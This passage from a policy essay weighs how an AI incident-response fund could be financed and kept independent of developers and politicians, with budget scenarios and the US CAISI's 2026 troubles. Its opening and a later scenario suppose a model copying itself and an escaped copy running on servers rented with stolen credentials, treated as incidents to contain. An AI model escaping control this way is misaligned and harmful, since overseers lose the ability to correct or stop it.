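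A single decision-maker avoids conflicting orders, but the response could stall if the Secretary hesitated or wanted to protect a favoured company. Seventy-two hours is also a long time if a model is already copying itself. The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acts with them, so it might not apply to a cloud company hosting an escaped copy against the developer's wishes. A response team would need a separate power to cut off that company's servers.

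### An illustrative $100 million fund

Suppose a country sets up a fund with $100 million a year. The split below is illustrative, and no evidence shows that these proportions are best.

| Source | Amount | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Taxpayers | $50m | Response team ($25m), incident desk ($10m), basic public tests ($10m), exercises ($5m) |
| Levy on developers | $35m | New test methods ($20m), computing power ($10m), saving towards a reserve ($5m) |
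| Charges for specific tests | $15m | Testing particular models before release |

Taxpayers pay the emergency staff, because their salaries should depend least on any company. A published formula divides the levy among developers, and each developer pays for the tests its own models need. In a normal year, the fund spends $95 million and saves $5 million. Once its reserve reaches $20 million, it reduces developers' bills instead of saving more.

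Developers can inspect the accounts, ask for an outside audit, comment on proposed test methods and point out factual errors in a draft report. They can't choose their evaluators, change the findings or stop a response. For trade secrets, the fund could adapt the FRONTIER Act's approach, under which developers would have to justify each redaction and an official would review disputed ones within 30 days.

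#### One developer refuses to pay

If a developer that owes 20% of the levy and 20% of the test charges refuses to pay either, the fund loses $10 million a year. The fund keeps testing that developer's models, because otherwise developers could avoid scrutiny by refusing to pay. It then takes in $90 million a year and spends $95 million. A full reserve can cover the difference for four years, which should be long enough for the fund to win in court.

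Billing the other developers for the missing $7 million levy would raise their shares by 25% and might lead them to refuse as well. The reserve is the better way to fill the gap, provided the law eventually forces the developer that refused to pay or bars it from the market. If contributions were voluntary, the reserve might never be repaid.

#### The legislature cuts public money

Suppose the legislature halves the taxpayers' share to $25 million. Developers still pay the same amount, but their payments now make up two-thirds of the fund's income instead of half. If the fund cuts only its basic public tests, it spends $85 million a year against an income of $75 million, and its reserve lasts two years. After that, it must dismiss responders or pay them from the levy.

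The levy could rise automatically to replace the money the legislature cut. That would protect the response team, but developers would then supply 75% of the budget, and legislators could easily save more by cutting again. The legislature's cut is harder for the fund to survive than one developer's refusal to pay, because it is larger and a court is unlikely to order the legislature to reverse it.

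#### The largest payer has an incident

Finally, suppose the largest developer pays $20 million, which is 40% of the levy and of the test charges. A cloud company finds the developer's model running on servers rented with stolen credentials and calls the response team, whose duty officer can act without asking the developer or the board. The developer can't stop the responders by withholding money, since taxpayers pay their salaries. But the responders still need the developer's engineers to explain the model, so the law has to require the developer to help and to preserve its records.

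If the response costs an extra $11 million and the developer goes bankrupt, the fund has $9 million left in reserve. It loses $20 million a year in income and saves $6 million on tests it no longer has to run. That leaves a gap of $9 million, which the reserve can cover for one year while the fund sets a new levy.

The fund could still lose its independence during the inquiry after an incident. A government that had praised the company and a board that had missed the warning signs might prefer a mild report. Choosing outside investigators at random, and legally requiring them to publish their findings, would make a mild one harder to arrange.

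### Political direction of public bodies

Taking control away from developers doesn't help much if politicians direct the findings instead. The recent history of the taxpayer-funded CAISI shows this risk. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, Collin Burns, after four days. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* attributes this to his ties to Anthropic, a former employer that was in a dispute with the administration. In May the Commerce Department deleted details of CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI from its website without explanation, according to Transformer. The halt to the centre's published assessments, mentioned earlier, came a month later.

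The centre also had little influence on the year's biggest decision about AI models. In June the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's most advanced models for almost three weeks. CAISI seems to have tested one of them days earlier, but Transformer reports that the outcome depended on a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. In November the centre still had no permanent leader and its staff were reporting to the White House, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

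These events vary in how strongly they suggest interference. The administration gave no reason for Fall's departure, which may have had nothing to do with politics. Someone could defend removing Burns as a precaution against favouring a former employer, but the centre's head of AI safety had also worked at OpenAI and still worked at the centre months later. The halt to publication is the clearest evidence because it directly kept findings from the public.

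Britain's experience suggests that public money itself is not the problem. Its AI Security Institute is also part of the government and has no direct regulatory powers. Yet according to Transformer, OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on recent models list several weaknesses that the institute found and none that CAISI found. The institute has far more money and staff than CAISI, which probably explains part of the difference. It could still face similar pressure under a government that wanted to control its findings.

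A levy would not have prevented any of the American interventions, since none of them depended on the centre's budget. A legal duty to publish might have prevented the most harmful one. Under the Massachusetts Senate amendment, private evaluators would publish their own reports, with limited redactions, so an official couldn't simply stop the release. The FRONTIER Act gives weaker protection because developers would publish the reports and the under secretary would settle disputes over redactions. If a company and an administration both wanted secrecy, they could hide a lot.

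### Expertise without seats, and donors without a say

A fund without industry seats on its board can still understand what it is testing if it hires expert staff. No developer oversees CAISI, yet it has, according to Transformer, some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. The harder problem is that many of the best candidates have worked for developers. Excluding them all would leave the fund with too few experts, so it would do better to keep them off cases involving their former employers and make them sell their shares.

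Requiring specialists to stand aside from incidents at the companies they came from could leave the fund short of staff. If half of its specialists in escaped models came from the largest developer, only the other half could respond when that developer had an incident. The fund would therefore need to recruit from several companies and train some people who had never worked for a developer.

Donors may also leave if they get no say. The imagined fund takes no donations, but a country that can't pass a levy may have no other way to raise private money. Its fund could ask donors to pay several years in advance and limit each donor to 10% of the fund's income. Losing a donor would then do no more damage than the developer's refusal in the example.

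A developer's cooperation is harder to replace than its money. The federal and Massachusetts proposals would require developers to give evaluators access to the records they need, but would also let developers set security rules. For some reviews, these could include limits on taking notes and copying documents. A developer that resented its lack of influence could apply them as strictly as the law allowed. The FRONTIER Act would require licensed evaluators to describe any important limits on their access, so readers would at least know what they could not see.
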